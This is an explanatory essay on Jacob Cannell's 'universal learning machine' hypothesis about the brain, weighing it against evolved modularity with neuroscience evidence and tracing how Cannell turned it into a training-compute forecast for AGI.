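# Jacob Cannell's "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine" and the case for scaling

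## What did Cannell claim about the brain?

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) is an essay by Jacob Cannell about how much of the human mind comes from genes and how much from experience. He posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site about human rationality, and argued that the brain is mainly a general learning system. He thought the genes supply machinery for learning, rewards to steer it and a rough layout, while an adult's skills, such as seeing, speaking and planning, come from what the system learns over a lifetime. Cannell called such a system a universal learning machine (ULM) and called the claim that the brain is one the "universal learning hypothesis". He concluded from it that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, could arrive around the time engineers can train artificial neural networks with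 about the brain's computing power.

That argument contains three claims, and they can fail separately. The cortex, the brain's layered outer sheet involved in perception, language, planning and voluntary movement, may be a general learner even if scaling up artificial learners never produces AGI. Scaling may also produce AGI with far more or far less computation than a brain uses.

Cannell describes himself on LessWrong as the owner of vast.ai, a compute-market startup, who is working towards aligned AI, meaning AI whose aims fit those of people. In 2015 he was arguing against something close to the standard view on the site. LessWrong's founding essays drew heavily on research into cognitive biases and on evolutionary psychology, and he wanted to replace the theory of the mind that came with evolutionary psychology.

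### Many modules or one learner

That theory is evolved modularity, and its best-known proponents are the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, start from the engineering point that something suited to one job is often useless for another. A screwdriver is no good for cutting planks, and a liver cannot pump blood. They reason that natural selection should therefore have given the brain many separate circuits, each suited to one problem that our hunter-gatherer ancestors faced again and again, such as finding safe food or recognising a face. A woman who used her food-choosing circuits to pick a mate, they suggest, might end up with a huge chocolate bar. They call these circuits modules and compare each to a small dedicated computer.

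Duchaine, Cosmides and Tooby argue in *Evolutionary psychology and the brain* that learning also depends on built-in expectations about the world. Without them, they say, a learner faces too many possible explanations of each experience to sort through, so modules come with these expectations, which they call crib sheets. For example, babies less than ten minutes old turn their eyes and heads towards face-like patterns but not towards scrambled versions of them. The three researchers borrow a comparison from C. R. Gallistel, who studies animal learning, that assuming one general-purpose learning process is like assuming one general-purpose sense organ that solves the problem of sensing.

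Evolved modularity allows for learning. Cosmides and Tooby hold that people acquire grammar, food aversions and snake phobias through different learning mechanisms, and they prefer to ask which instincts caused the learning rather than whether instinct or learning caused the behaviour. In *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, the philosophers Woodward and Cowie object that this openness is mostly nominal, because evolutionary psychologists' detailed arguments usually assume that genes tightly constrain how each module develops. They add that evolutionary psychologists use several different criteria for what a module is and switch between them. Cannell described the rival view in its strong form, in which most mental algorithms are largely innate and learning mainly adjusts them and fills in data. But he said the two views differ in degree, over how much task-specific information is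 in the genome and how much the organism acquires.

The opposing tradition goes back to the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In its memoir of him, the National Academy of Sciences credits him with discovering in 1957 that the cortex consists of vertical columns of cooperating nerve cells. In 1978 he proposed that these columns do qualitatively similar processing everywhere in the neocortex (the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex). He saw "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex", as quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, and thought the same of the sensory areas. On this view, a region is visual largely because of what it connects to. Jeff Hawkins popularised the idea in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, where he credited Mountcastle with the conclusion that all cortical regions perform a common algorithm. The Information Philosopher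 objects that Mountcastle wrote only of a similar processing function. The objection is fair, because two pieces of tissue can look alike and process signals in similar ways without following the same learning rule.

In *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (2012), three Google researchers, Dean, Corrado and Shlens, called the stronger version the single algorithm hypothesis and defended it with serious qualifications. They also defended the hypothesis that the mind consists mainly of modular cortical circuits. The two hypotheses are compatible because one learning algorithm can produce very different specialised models when trained on different inputs. The best computational work they cite, by Andrew Saxe and colleagues, covered only the primary sensory areas, and Dean and colleagues left open whether the frontal regions that organise plans and goals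 need a more sophisticated kind of inference.

Cannell described the ULM as a combination of other researchers' proposals and his own label as a rebranding. He thought the new name was justified by the role of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that theories of the cortex tend to leave out. A uniform cortex is a set of interchangeable processors, so something has to assign work to each of them. Cannell argued that the basal ganglia learn to do this.

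### What makes a learning machine universal

An untrained ULM has three parts. The prior is whatever is built into the system before it receives any data, and it makes some models of the world (or, equivalently, some programs) more probable than others. The initial utility function scores outcomes, and the learning machinery revises the system's program. Cannell expects the prior to be extremely small, in bits, compared with the model the machine eventually learns, though he admits that one can always smuggle in innate abilities through the prior.

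Each cycle starts with a sensory observation. The learning machinery then uses some computation to revise a probability distribution over possible programs, in which each program's probability is proportional to its expected utility. The current program turns the input into a motor command, the command changes something in the world, and the next observation carries the result. For example, if a machine has three candidate programs with expected rewards of 1, 1 and 2, their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the third program then does worse than expected and its expected reward drops to 0.5, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the machine's behaviour shifts accordingly. Cannell calls this approximately "Bayesian", in quotation marks. The quotation marks are appropriate because ordinary Bayesian updating weighs a hypothesis by how well it predicted the data rather than by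 its expected reward, and Cannell gives no equation that connects the two.

A ULM can also apply the process to its own ways of learning, and Cannell treats this continuous self-improvement as the defining feature. One reader objected that people have no conscious access to most of their brain's workings, so the brain at best approximates a ULM, and that an ideal ULM would not have needed to invent the calculator. Cannell answered that introspection is one more skill a learner may or may not acquire. His answer is consistent with his definition, but the human brain still falls some way short of the ideal.

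The word "universal" comes from a comparison with the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, which can compute anything computable given enough time and memory. A ULM can compute the same things and also writes its own program. Like Turing machines, ULMs are equally general at any size. This describes what is possible in the limit, not how long a particular machine takes or how many examples it needs. Cannell gives the example of an Intel 486, a processor from 1989, which is still a general-purpose computer even if it cannot finish some calculation within a human lifetime.

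A dispute in the essay's comments shows how much harder it can be to learn a solution than to represent it. The parity problem asks whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd or an even number of ones. A neural network with a handful of units can represent the solution. Learning it from examples is hard because flipping any single digit reverses the answer, so a half-right rule scores little better than chance. One critic of Cannell wrote that no machine-learning system could learn such functions efficiently. Another reader then trained a small network to do it in a few minutes on a laptop, after much trial and error over the settings, but conceded that the method did no better than a brute-force search through simple circuits. When Google DeepMind reported success with a more sophisticated network soon afterwards, the critic raised his estimate of how general neural networks are.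 Every network in that exchange could represent the answer, but how well it learned the answer depended on its priors, in the form of its architecture and settings. Cannell agreed that practical learners depend on good priors, and he thought the success of deep learning showed that a little prior information helps a great deal.

### What the genes supply

Cannell allows three things to be innate, so his hypothesis is not a blank slate. They are the learning and reward machinery, which he grants is somewhat complicated; the initial rough architecture; and a small library of simple circuits, which he compares to a computer's operating system. The circuits include the brainstem's movement pattern generators and some primitive sensory abilities in newborns. In the comments, he wrote that the brain is "certainly not a pure ULM" and mentioned a theory that a pattern generator gives the visual cortex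 a vague face detector before birth, which would account for the newborns in Cosmides and Tooby's example.

Cannell's most quoted number comes from his claim that the adult mind, measured by its algorithmic information, is "99.999% a cultural/memetic construct". A reader pointed out that a patch of cortex which adapts to signals from the eye is learning, but not learning culture, and Cannell agreed that "environmental construct" would have been better. He gives no calculation for the number. A share of information also doesn't measure influence, since a very short piece of genetic code that makes sugar pleasant and falling frightening can shape everything an animal later learns.

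Readers immediately raised sexual attraction as a difficult case. It is plainly not a cultural invention, yet it responds to complicated things like faces, which the cortex has to learn to recognise. An innate drive would therefore have to find the right learned concept in a network whose contents differ from person to person. Cannell proposed that the genome encodes a crude detector for something face-sized that stays nearby for minutes, makes speech-like sounds and smells human. Meanwhile, the cortex learns a far better model of people. In adolescence, hormones activate innate routines that locate this model and connect it to the drive. He later called the general mechanism correlation-guided proxy matching. As the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) presents it in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, the crude detector and the learned model tend to be active at the same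 moments, and the innate circuit locates the learned model through that correlation.

Byrnes accepts most of this but thinks Cannell makes the innate drives too simple. He estimated that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and Cannell found the figure reasonable. They disagree about what the function contains. Byrnes believes in an innate drive for social status, whereas Cannell thinks children learn to seek status very early because of a general drive to control their surroundings.

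### A tour of the brain, ending at the router

Cannell sorts the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons into six main subsystems. The neocortex does most of the computing. Each of its modules is a flat array of neurons, five or six layers deep, that can take on different tasks depending on its training. The primary visual area alone has about 200 million neurons, but he sees no reason to think its starting design is more complex than any other module's. The cerebellum is a second bank of processors, with a simpler layout and more involvement in movement. The thalamus relays signals. The hippocampal complex works as a database. It receives compressed descriptions of scenes from the sensory areas, stores them for the medium term, and can run the process backwards to expand a description into a remembered or imagined scene.

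Cannell claimed that the amygdala and the associated limbic reward system supply the value function, the running estimate of how good or bad things are. In his example, infants have basic taste detectors and very simple likes and dislikes. Feedback from digestion and general wellbeing then refines those values, which is how some adults come to enjoy coffee and beer.

Cannell says the core function of the basal ganglia is to select actions, and he argues that a system able to choose between movements can also choose between tasks, or between routes for information inside the brain. Reading a word aloud requires sending the output of visual areas to areas that control speech, while counting apples requires sending similar output elsewhere. If the basal ganglia can learn which routes to open and in what order, the brain can assemble something like a program out of general-purpose parts.

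He illustrates this with a model that he calls extremely oversimplified. It has N cortical modules, each of which can send its output to any module, including itself, so there are N² possible connections. Each connection has a gate that multiplies the signal, blocking it at 0 and passing it in full at 1. The controller therefore needs N² outputs, one for each gate. If its N² units also all connect to one another, it needs (N²)² = N⁴ internal connections.

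| Modules (N) | Gates (N²) | Connections inside the controller (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Cannell thinks the fully connected design is feasible only up to about 100 modules, but he does not explain the cut-off. He estimates that the whole brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and N⁴ reaches that total at around 3,200 modules. The figure of 100 is therefore a guess about how many modules a fairly small structure could support, not a hard limit. Sparse wiring would allow many more, and he thinks the real wiring is probably sparse.

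Cannell is fairly open about the gaps in the evidence. He reports general agreement about routing itself, but is unsure whether the basal ganglia control every pairing or use a less demanding scheme, choosing only the sender or only the receiver. He labels as speculation the idea that feedback connections train the cortex through something like target propagation, a proposed biological substitute for the error-correcting method used in artificial networks. He also notes that full tests of the larger models would have to wait for more computing power. The architecture is therefore best read as showing that known brain structures *could* implement a ULM, and is much weaker evidence that they do.

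### Biases, and what would count against him

Many of Cannell's readers took systematic errors of judgment as signs of innate mental shortcuts, such as the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Cannell replied that this assumes what it needs to prove. He argued that if people learn all their cognitive algorithms, a bias is evidence of an algorithm they have not had the time, energy or motivation to learn, and a person's educational history matters most. He did not deny that the brain has intrinsic limits.

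The reinterpretation is coherent, but it shows less than it seems to. The reader who had corrected Cannell about culture observed that circuits might learn the availability heuristic at a very low level, from the kind of data they handle, much as a patch of cortex becomes visual. School lessons would not undo a bias learned that way, so a bias can be both learned and stubborn. Another reader asked why particular biases seem to be universal. Under Cannell's framework, similar learners with similar bodies in a similar world may converge on similar shortcuts, but innate shortcuts would produce the same pattern. The existence of biases therefore does little to decide between the two hypotheses.

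One worry is that no evidence could refute Cannell's hypothesis that the brain is a universal learning machine. On his account, biases don't refute it, and neither do things that people fail to learn, because of the argument about the 486. When critics pointed out that damage to specific brain regions causes specific disabilities, Cannell answered that once software has settled into hardware, damage to one is damage to the other. He attributed newborn horses' ability to walk within hours to the brainstem's innate library. Each reply is reasonable, but together they make the thesis compatible with almost any observation of behaviour.

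Cannell named two kinds of evidence that would distinguish a universal learning machine (ULM) from a brain whose complexity mostly evolved. The first is anatomical structures and wiring that directly implement a ULM. The second is how powerful the brain's learning is. If the brain can search widely for good solutions and coordinate changes across distant regions, then complex abilities can come from experience. If it can make only small local adjustments, evolution must have already built in most of the complexity. Evidence that learning is this limited would refute the ULM hypothesis, though the reach of learning is hard to measure in a living brain.

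Psychologists have tried to separate learned biases from evolved ones more directly. Cosmides and Tooby (2013), in a later review also titled *Evolutionary Psychology*, describe an experiment that Joshua New and colleagues published in 2007. Subjects tried to spot the one difference between two rapidly alternating photographs of a natural scene. If experience alone trains attention, modern students should notice changes to vehicles at least as well as changes to animals, because vehicles are more dangerous to them. Instead, subjects caught changes to animals faster and more accurately, and they noticed a small bird at the edge of a scene sooner than a large building in the middle. Control tasks showed that neither simple visual features nor how interesting people found the objects explained the result.

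The result is evidence against the view that the brain learns with no innate biases, which Cannell never defended. He could explain it by a crude innate animal detector that links to the learned category through proxy matching. But each explanation of this kind adds to the library of innate circuits, and he never says how large that library could grow before it no longer counted as small.

The two sides also agree more about learning than their slogans suggest. When challenged in the comments, Cannell wrote that different brain modules probably implement different learning rules, but all of them learn. Cosmides and Tooby also believe in several kinds of learning, but they think evolution fitted each kind to a particular subject, such as grammar or snakes. Cannell's modules could in principle learn anything their inputs contain.

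That difference can be tested in the cortex. The rival hypothesis, as Cannell defined it, is that particular cortical regions rely on complex innate circuitry for particular tasks. He held that this had been disproved by experiments in which cortex learns to process a sense it does not normally handle. By the same standard, it would count against his own view if a cortical region developed elaborate circuitry for one task without the relevant experience, or could not take on a different task when its inputs changed early in life.

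## Does the neuroscience support a general-purpose cortex?

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell based his case for a general-purpose cortex mainly on three lines of research, in which ferrets saw with their auditory cortex, people learned to use signals on the tongue, and blind people found their way by echo. He told a critic that together they were "decisive" against innate cortical modules. The ferret experiments come closest to justifying that claim. The other two show that people can learn to use unfamiliar signals, which might also be possible with a brain full of specialised regions.

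### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

Signals from the eye normally reach the primary visual cortex through one relay in the thalamus, and signals from the ear reach the primary auditory cortex through another. In newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT redirected fibres from the eye into the auditory relay and left the cortex alone. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports that the auditory cortex of the grown animals had cells that responded to lines at particular angles. Cells that responded to similar angles were grouped in patches, as they are in visual cortex, and the sideways connections between cells had also come to resemble those in visual cortex.

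In a companion experiment, von Melchner and colleagues trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds (*Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, 2000). Damage to the ordinary visual pathway did not significantly affect the ferrets' performance, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex took away most of their ability to detect lights on the affected side.

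That second result addresses an objection from V_V, the most persistent critic in the essay's comments. V_V suspected that the original visual regions were still processing the visual input and that the brain had merely learned to route signals to them. Cannell replied that electrodes had recorded vision in the auditory cortex. Recordings alone could not have settled the question, but the lesions do, in Cannell's favour. He is wrong, however, to write that the fibres went to auditory cortex "instead of" visual cortex. The ordinary visual route still existed, which is why the researchers had to test it.

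The ferrets only had to notice a light, though. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that this requires only generic signal detection, and that nobody showed that the animals used their new map of angles. They count a change as reorganisation only if a region gains a new input and a new computation, and behaviour depends on both. They also point out that primary visual and auditory cortex start with much the same basic circuit. Sur's group had already suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations whichever sense supplies the input.

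This explanation weakens Cannell's case less than it might seem to, because Mountcastle's hypothesis predicts that two sensory areas will run similar operations on different inputs. It is harder to extend the claim from sensory cortex to the whole cortex. When a reader asked Cannell whether anyone had seen cortex rewired for a drastically different purpose, such as motor cortex taking sensory input, he could offer only a vague memory. Makin and Krakauer ask the same about prefrontal cortex and call it an open question. Bioprocess Online (2000) quotes Sur as saying that other areas could take over from a lost visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice".

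### Tongues and echoes

Cannell's second case is weaker, and he gets its history backwards. He credits Nicolas Vuillerme and colleagues with showing in 2009 that the brain can learn to process feedback on the tongue, and says a device for tongue-based vision grew out of this research. But Vuillerme (2007), in *Artificial Tongue-Placed Tactile Biofeedback for perceptual supplementation*, traces the idea to Paul Bach-y-Rita, whose first devices turned images into touch with 400 small stimulators on the skin. He later switched to electrical stimulation of the tongue. After enough training, users perceived an image in space rather than a touch.

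Cannell seems to have had in mind a balance experiment, *Sensory supplementation through tongue electrotactile stimulation to preserve head stabilization in space*. Nine healthy young men with normal vision stood as still as they could, in some trials with electrodes on the tongue signalling how their heads were tilted. Their heads moved more from side to side when they could not see, but with the signal on, the difference between seeing and not seeing was no longer significant. The experimenters measured head movements, not brain activity, so the result cannot show that any part of the cortex changed function. The men may have used the cortex that always handles touch on the tongue.

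Cannell wrote that the echolocation researchers used "MRI and PET scans", but Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011), in *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation*, used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The PET study they discuss was done earlier by other researchers, on people using an ultrasonic device. Thaler and colleagues scanned two blind men who get around by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and two sighted men who do not. One of the blind men had lost his eyes at 13 months, and the other had lost his sight at 14 years. The researchers recorded the clicks and echoes with microphones in the men's ears and played them back in the scanner. From the recordings alone, the man blinded as a baby could tell when a pole was three degrees off straight ahead.

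The important comparison was between outdoor recordings that contained faint echoes and matched recordings that did not. The echoes increased activity in the blind men's calcarine cortex, which contains the primary visual area, but made no detectable difference in their auditory cortex. Neither sighted man showed a difference anywhere. Cannell concluded that echolocators rely predominantly on repurposed visual cortex, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The blind men's auditory cortex responded strongly to both sets of recordings. Thaler and colleagues also did not disrupt the visual cortex to test whether the skill depended on it, as the ferret researchers had done with auditory cortex. They had no blind participants who didn't echolocate, so it is hard to separate the effect of the skill from the effect of blindness.

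Later studies have strengthened the finding, though their samples are still small. The meta-analysis *Neural substrates of spatial processing and navigation in blindness* includes two further fMRI studies of active echolocation, one with five blind and eight sighted people and the other with six blind and three sighted. In both, blind participants used parts of the occipital cortex, the region at the back of the brain that is mostly visual in sighted people. García-Lázaro and Teng (2026), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation*, found that four blind experts located echoes significantly better than 21 sighted novices, and that the experts became more precise as they heard more clicks. So the skill is real, and visual cortex probably takes part in it. Cannell also infers that the brain must be carrying out "global" optimisation across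 distant regions, but none of these researchers tested how the brain learns the skill.

### When a sense is missing from birth

Cannell wrote that for a universal learner "the data is what matters", and in the end all that matters. If that holds for the cortex, a region that never receives its usual data should learn a different function from whatever data it receives instead. Makin and Krakauer reviewed decades of studies of blindness, deafness and brain injury and concluded that this does not happen.

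Their best example is a study in which three deaf cats outperformed three hearing cats at locating objects far out in peripheral vision. The experimenters then cooled a part of the auditory cortex that normally helps cats locate sounds, temporarily switching it off. The deaf cats lost their advantage, and the hearing cats' vision was unaffected. In the deaf cats, the region was still used to locate things, but by sight instead of sound. Switching off their primary auditory cortex had no effect on their vision.

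A similar pattern appears in people. One area that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people responds to the feel of body shapes in blind people. When blind people hear sounds from different categories of object, activity in their visual cortex is organised much as it is when sighted people see those objects. Some of that information about sounds is also present in sighted people's visual cortex, so Makin and Krakauer think blindness strengthens connections everyone has. They argue that the cortex is never "pluripotent", even early in life.

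Some visual circuitry also seems to develop without visual experience. After surgeons removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who had been blind from birth, the children could immediately see something and were fooled by the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make two equal bars look unequal. Makin and Krakauer acknowledge that a little light may have reached the children's eyes before surgery. They also cite a study in which fish formed working visual circuits without any neural activity during development, though fish have no neocortex.

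This is good evidence against the idea that inputs alone decide what a region does, but weaker evidence that genes supply the content. Blind and sighted people both learn about bodies, and if the same long-range connections carry that knowledge to the same place, the region will look similar in both groups even if everything in it is learned.

Research on faces supports this reading. In 2017, Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing any faces did not develop the usual face-selective patches of cortex, though they did develop patches for other categories. In 2020, N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues reported that people blind from birth have face-selective responses in the usual part of the brain when they feel 3D-printed faces with their hands. The two results are consistent if a face patch needs experience of faces, though not necessarily by sight, and if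 existing connections determine where the patch forms. This evidence isn't conclusive, because it compares monkeys with humans.

### V_V's objections

V_V thought that a general learning system, if the brain has one, is more likely an inefficient fallback for when the specialised modules fail. He first pointed out that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and often in other species, down to the differences between left and right. An artificial network trained twice from different random starting points spreads its features over its units differently each time, so he expected a learned layout to vary from person to person.

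Cannell answered that location could explain most of the pattern. Visual cortex, he argued, becomes visual because it is the closest to the visual input. V_V objected that the eyes are at the front of the head and the visual cortex is at the back. Cannell replied that the signals first go through the thalamus, in the middle of the brain, so moving visual cortex nearer the eyes would gain nothing.

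The geography reply works well for the sensory areas. When experimenters rewired the ferrets, the map changed too, and connections also seem to explain where face patches form. But the reply still relies on some innate structure. If genes reliably route certain inputs to certain places, and connect those places to the right partners, they already determine a good part of the design. Cannell counts this as the brain's "initial rough architecture", but it looks much less rough than that phrase suggests. He had no specific answer about left and right.

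In a second objection, V_V asked why a universal learner doesn't rebuild a lost skill, such as recognising faces, somewhere else in the brain when one region is damaged, especially if that region was malformed from birth. Cannell compared the loss to software lost along with its hardware, which explains why the skill disappears but not why it fails to come back. He added that people do recover from strokes, slowly, by relearning.

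Strokes around the time of birth are a good test of this, because a newborn has few learned skills to lose and a lifetime to acquire them. Makin and Krakauer report that recovery is often poor and that most of these children develop lifelong disabilities. Language is a partial exception. Some children with left-hemisphere damage develop normal language, which they process in the matching areas on the right, but those areas already take part in language in healthy people, so they are extending an existing role. Mice show the same pattern on a small scale. After researchers destroyed the patch of cortex serving one whisker, no neighbouring cells switched to that whisker. Nearby cells that already responded to it grew more responsive, but only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers and forced the mouse to rely on it.

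Cannell's reply therefore does not answer the strong version of V_V's objection. Cortex can take over a lost function if it was already partly equipped for it, but there is little evidence that it can do so otherwise. In Cannell's favor, large strokes also destroy the wiring beneath the cortex, which would handicap any learner.

Adult maps seem to change even less. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) found that the lips' territory in the brain's map of the body did not spread into the hand's after an arm was amputated. Neuroscientists had believed for decades that the face takes over the hand's territory. The study scanned three adults before a planned amputation and for up to five years afterwards, alongside 16 people with both arms. The three patients moved their fingers in the first scans and tried to move their missing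 fingers in the later ones. A classifier trained on the earlier scans could identify which phantom finger a patient was moving with about 90% accuracy in two of the patients, after six months and a year and a half, and with 67% accuracy in the third after five years, all well above chance. Makin co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent of her earlier review.

The study is strong evidence against takeover in adults, but weaker evidence against Cannell's hypothesis, because a map learned in childhood could last for decades. This is particularly so if, as Schone and colleagues suggest, signals from elsewhere in the brain maintain the map after the hand is lost. They also note that other researchers have seen remapping in children.

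V_V's last example was newborn horses, which walk within hours. Cannell attributed this to innate brainstem circuits, which is a good enough answer because his claim is about the cortex. He tried to go further by citing experiments in which researchers removed animals' cortex and found that rabbits depend on it much less for movement than large primates do. V_V correctly replied that this shows how much a species uses its cortex, not whether the cortex is general-purpose.

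### How much fits in a genome

Cannell also argued that the genome is too small to specify an adult mind, though he didn't work out the numbers. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and carries at most 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. By Cannell's figures, the brain has about 100 trillion synapses connecting 100 billion neurons. It takes about 37 bits to identify one neuron among 100 billion, so listing where every synapse leads would take around 3.7 quadrillion bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even one bit per synapse would be about 17,000 times too much.

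So the genome can't list every connection in the brain, but learning doesn't have to determine all of them. A short rule such as "connect each cell to its near neighbours" can specify billions of connections. Cannell relies on this himself when he says that evolution builds large cortical modules by repeating a simple pattern. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued against learning-centred views on these grounds. He said that evolution has to compress the brain's wiring through a "genomic bottleneck", and that the compressed rules still produce newborn brains with enough structure for a great deal of innate behaviour and very fast learning.

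The genome has plenty of room for what Zador proposes, even though much of it serves other functions. Five thousand lines of pseudocode, which is in line with Byrnes's estimate for the human reward function, come to 2 million bits at 50 characters a line and 8 bits a character, or about 0.03% of the genome. Cannell's better argument in the same passage was that evolution finds simple designs far more easily than complicated ones, though he admitted that this is difficult to quantify.

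### Byrnes's division of the brain

In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes says he would start from the universal learning machine when studying the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, thalamus, cerebellum and striatum (the main input area of the basal ganglia). He would start from evolved modularity when studying the hypothalamus and brainstem. There he would look for many small components that the genome specifies individually, such as a cluster of cells in the hypothalamus that coordinates behaviour related to hunger.

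On this view, newborns can prefer faces without any innate face module in the cortex. Byrnes points to evidence that the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the brainstem, contains a crude detector for three dark blobs in a rough triangle, a pattern that faces happen to fit. Mice have a comparable detector for birds of prey, which responds to a dark blob expanding in the upper part of the visual field.

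Byrnes's division fits the evidence better than either theory does alone, though the studies of deafness and early stroke count somewhat against his account of the cortex. He allows for differences between cortical regions, which he compares to the architecture and settings that an engineer chooses before training a network. If Makin and Krakauer are even half right, those settings quite tightly limit what each region can become.

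Cannell and Byrnes disagree more about the other half, including how many separate drives it contains. Cannell thinks most human motives grow out of curiosity and "empowerment" (roughly, keeping many future options open), and that nearly all the exceptions concern sex. Byrnes adds raising children and helping relatives to the exceptions. He also doubts that an infant could work out which actions will leave it with more options, so he thinks humans evolved simple substitutes, such as a fear of heights. Cannell answers that infants don't need to work this out, because the general drive for control that he uses to explain status-seeking rewards them first for controlling their own limbs and later for influencing what their parents think.

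Cannell and Byrnes argued the point over landscapes. People in many countries like pictures with water and trees, and some evolutionary psychologists explain this as an inherited taste for good habitats. Byrnes thinks there is probably some simple visual pattern that people find pleasant from birth and that would have drawn their ancestors to safer places, though neither man believes the genome contains a water detector or a tree detector. He reasons that an animal in the wrong place may get no warning before it starves or is eaten, and it can't learn from a fatal mistake. That is a good argument for animals in general, but it doesn't show that the drive exists in humans or explains their taste in pictures. Cannell thinks curiosity is enough, because people like scenes that offer new information. Byrnes asked how much information someone could get from an empty river they had seen from their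 window for three years. He thought roughly none, while Cannell pointed to the changing light and weather, and to the chance of going out to explore.

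## How does a theory of the brain become a forecast about AI?

The argument over innate drives matters little for Cannell's forecast, which depends on how the cortex learns and how much computing it does. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* he moved from the brain to AGI in a few paragraphs. The argument comes to four steps:

1. The brain's learning architecture is simple and general, and most mental abilities come from what it learns.
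2. Deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers, also combines a small prior with a general learning algorithm.
3. For learners of this kind, ability depends mainly on computing power and data.
4. AGI should therefore arrive around the time engineers can train networks with about as many neurons and synapses as a brain.

Cannell thought this time was close. In 2015 a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip researchers use to train neural networks, could handle about 10 million artificial neurons and 10 billion connections. By his figures the brain has 10,000 times as many of each, so a brain-sized network would take roughly 10,000 GPUs, and he thought a large organisation might soon manage that. The real gap was wider, though, because many of the artificial connections shared one stored number, whereas each synapse has its own strength.

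For the second and third steps, Cannell pointed to how quickly deep learning had taken over image recognition, speech recognition and Atari games. But V_V, the critic who had pressed him on brain damage and newborn horses, wrote that engineers had to adapt each network's design and settings to its task, and that a network trained on a million pairs of translated sentences still translated worse than a person. Because people learn from far fewer examples, V_V inferred that they have stronger priors. If so, a brain-sized network could need much more training than a brain does, and the fourth step could fail even if the first three hold.

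Cannell also appealed to the economist Robin Hanson, whose view of AI progress he thought the universal learning hypothesis supported. In a long series of blog posts, Hanson had debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote most of LessWrong's founding essays, about whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team finds one big innovation in AI architecture and its system then races ahead. Hanson expected future AI to owe its abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", with new architecture as a minor addition.

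The support is weaker than it looks, because a simple brain favours Hanson only if researchers already have most of the algorithm and mainly lack the computing power to use it. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-maker interested in risks from AI, told Hanson that a few more advances as large as deep learning might be enough to match human intelligence. Hanson summarised its reasoning as a belief that the brain relies on a fairly small number of algorithms or large-scale features. That belief is close to Cannell's first step, and it is a reason to expect a sudden jump, because whoever finds the last missing algorithm gets most of the benefit at once. Cannell himself wrote that AGI "may appear suddenly".

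### Training compute as a measure of intelligence

In 2022 Cannell turned the argument into a formula, P = CT, where C is the number of operations a network performs in one cycle and T is the number of cycles in its training. He called the total, P, "cumulative optimization power", which is another name for training compute. He claimed that the abilities of the best systems, biological or artificial, are roughly proportional to P, provided that the architecture and learning algorithm are flexible and efficient and the network's storage capacity roughly matches the amount of data it learns from.

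Counting training was an improvement on counting neurons, because a brain-sized network can do nothing until it has learned something. For a brain, Cannell counts one operation per synapse per cycle and 100 cycles a second. A cat has about 1.2 × 10¹² synapses, and he considers it mature after 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or nearly eight months:

P = (1.2 × 10¹²) × 100 × (2 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10²¹

For a human he uses 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years:

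P = (2 × 10¹⁴) × 100 × 10⁹ = 2 × 10²⁵

He rounds this to 10²⁵. The two cut-offs are not quite comparable, because a cat also keeps learning after it matures. Over a 15-year life, its total would be more than 20 times higher.

The figure of 100 cycles a second matters more. That is roughly the fastest rate at which synapses work, and Cannell puts the average at about one signal a second. Using the average rate lowers the human figure a hundredfold, to 2 × 10²³. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so by that count it had already passed the human figure. Cannell defends the higher figure by arguing that a brain does no work at a silent synapse, while the usual AI hardware carries out every multiplication, including those by zero. He estimates that the brain's 10¹⁴ operations a second are equivalent to "perhaps" 10¹⁶ on such hardware. The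 reasoning is sensible, but the forecast depends on the factor of 100, which is a guess.

Some rows from his table show the pattern he had in mind:

| System | Training compute (operations) | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 10¹¹ | Simple worm behaviour |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | General control of a body |
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | Classifying images |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ | General control of a body |
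| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | Ambush, play, curiosity |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | Tools and plans |
| VPT (2022) | 5 × 10²² | Playing Minecraft |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Many language tasks |
| Human language areas | 10²⁴ | Human language |
| Human brain | 10²⁵ | General intelligence |
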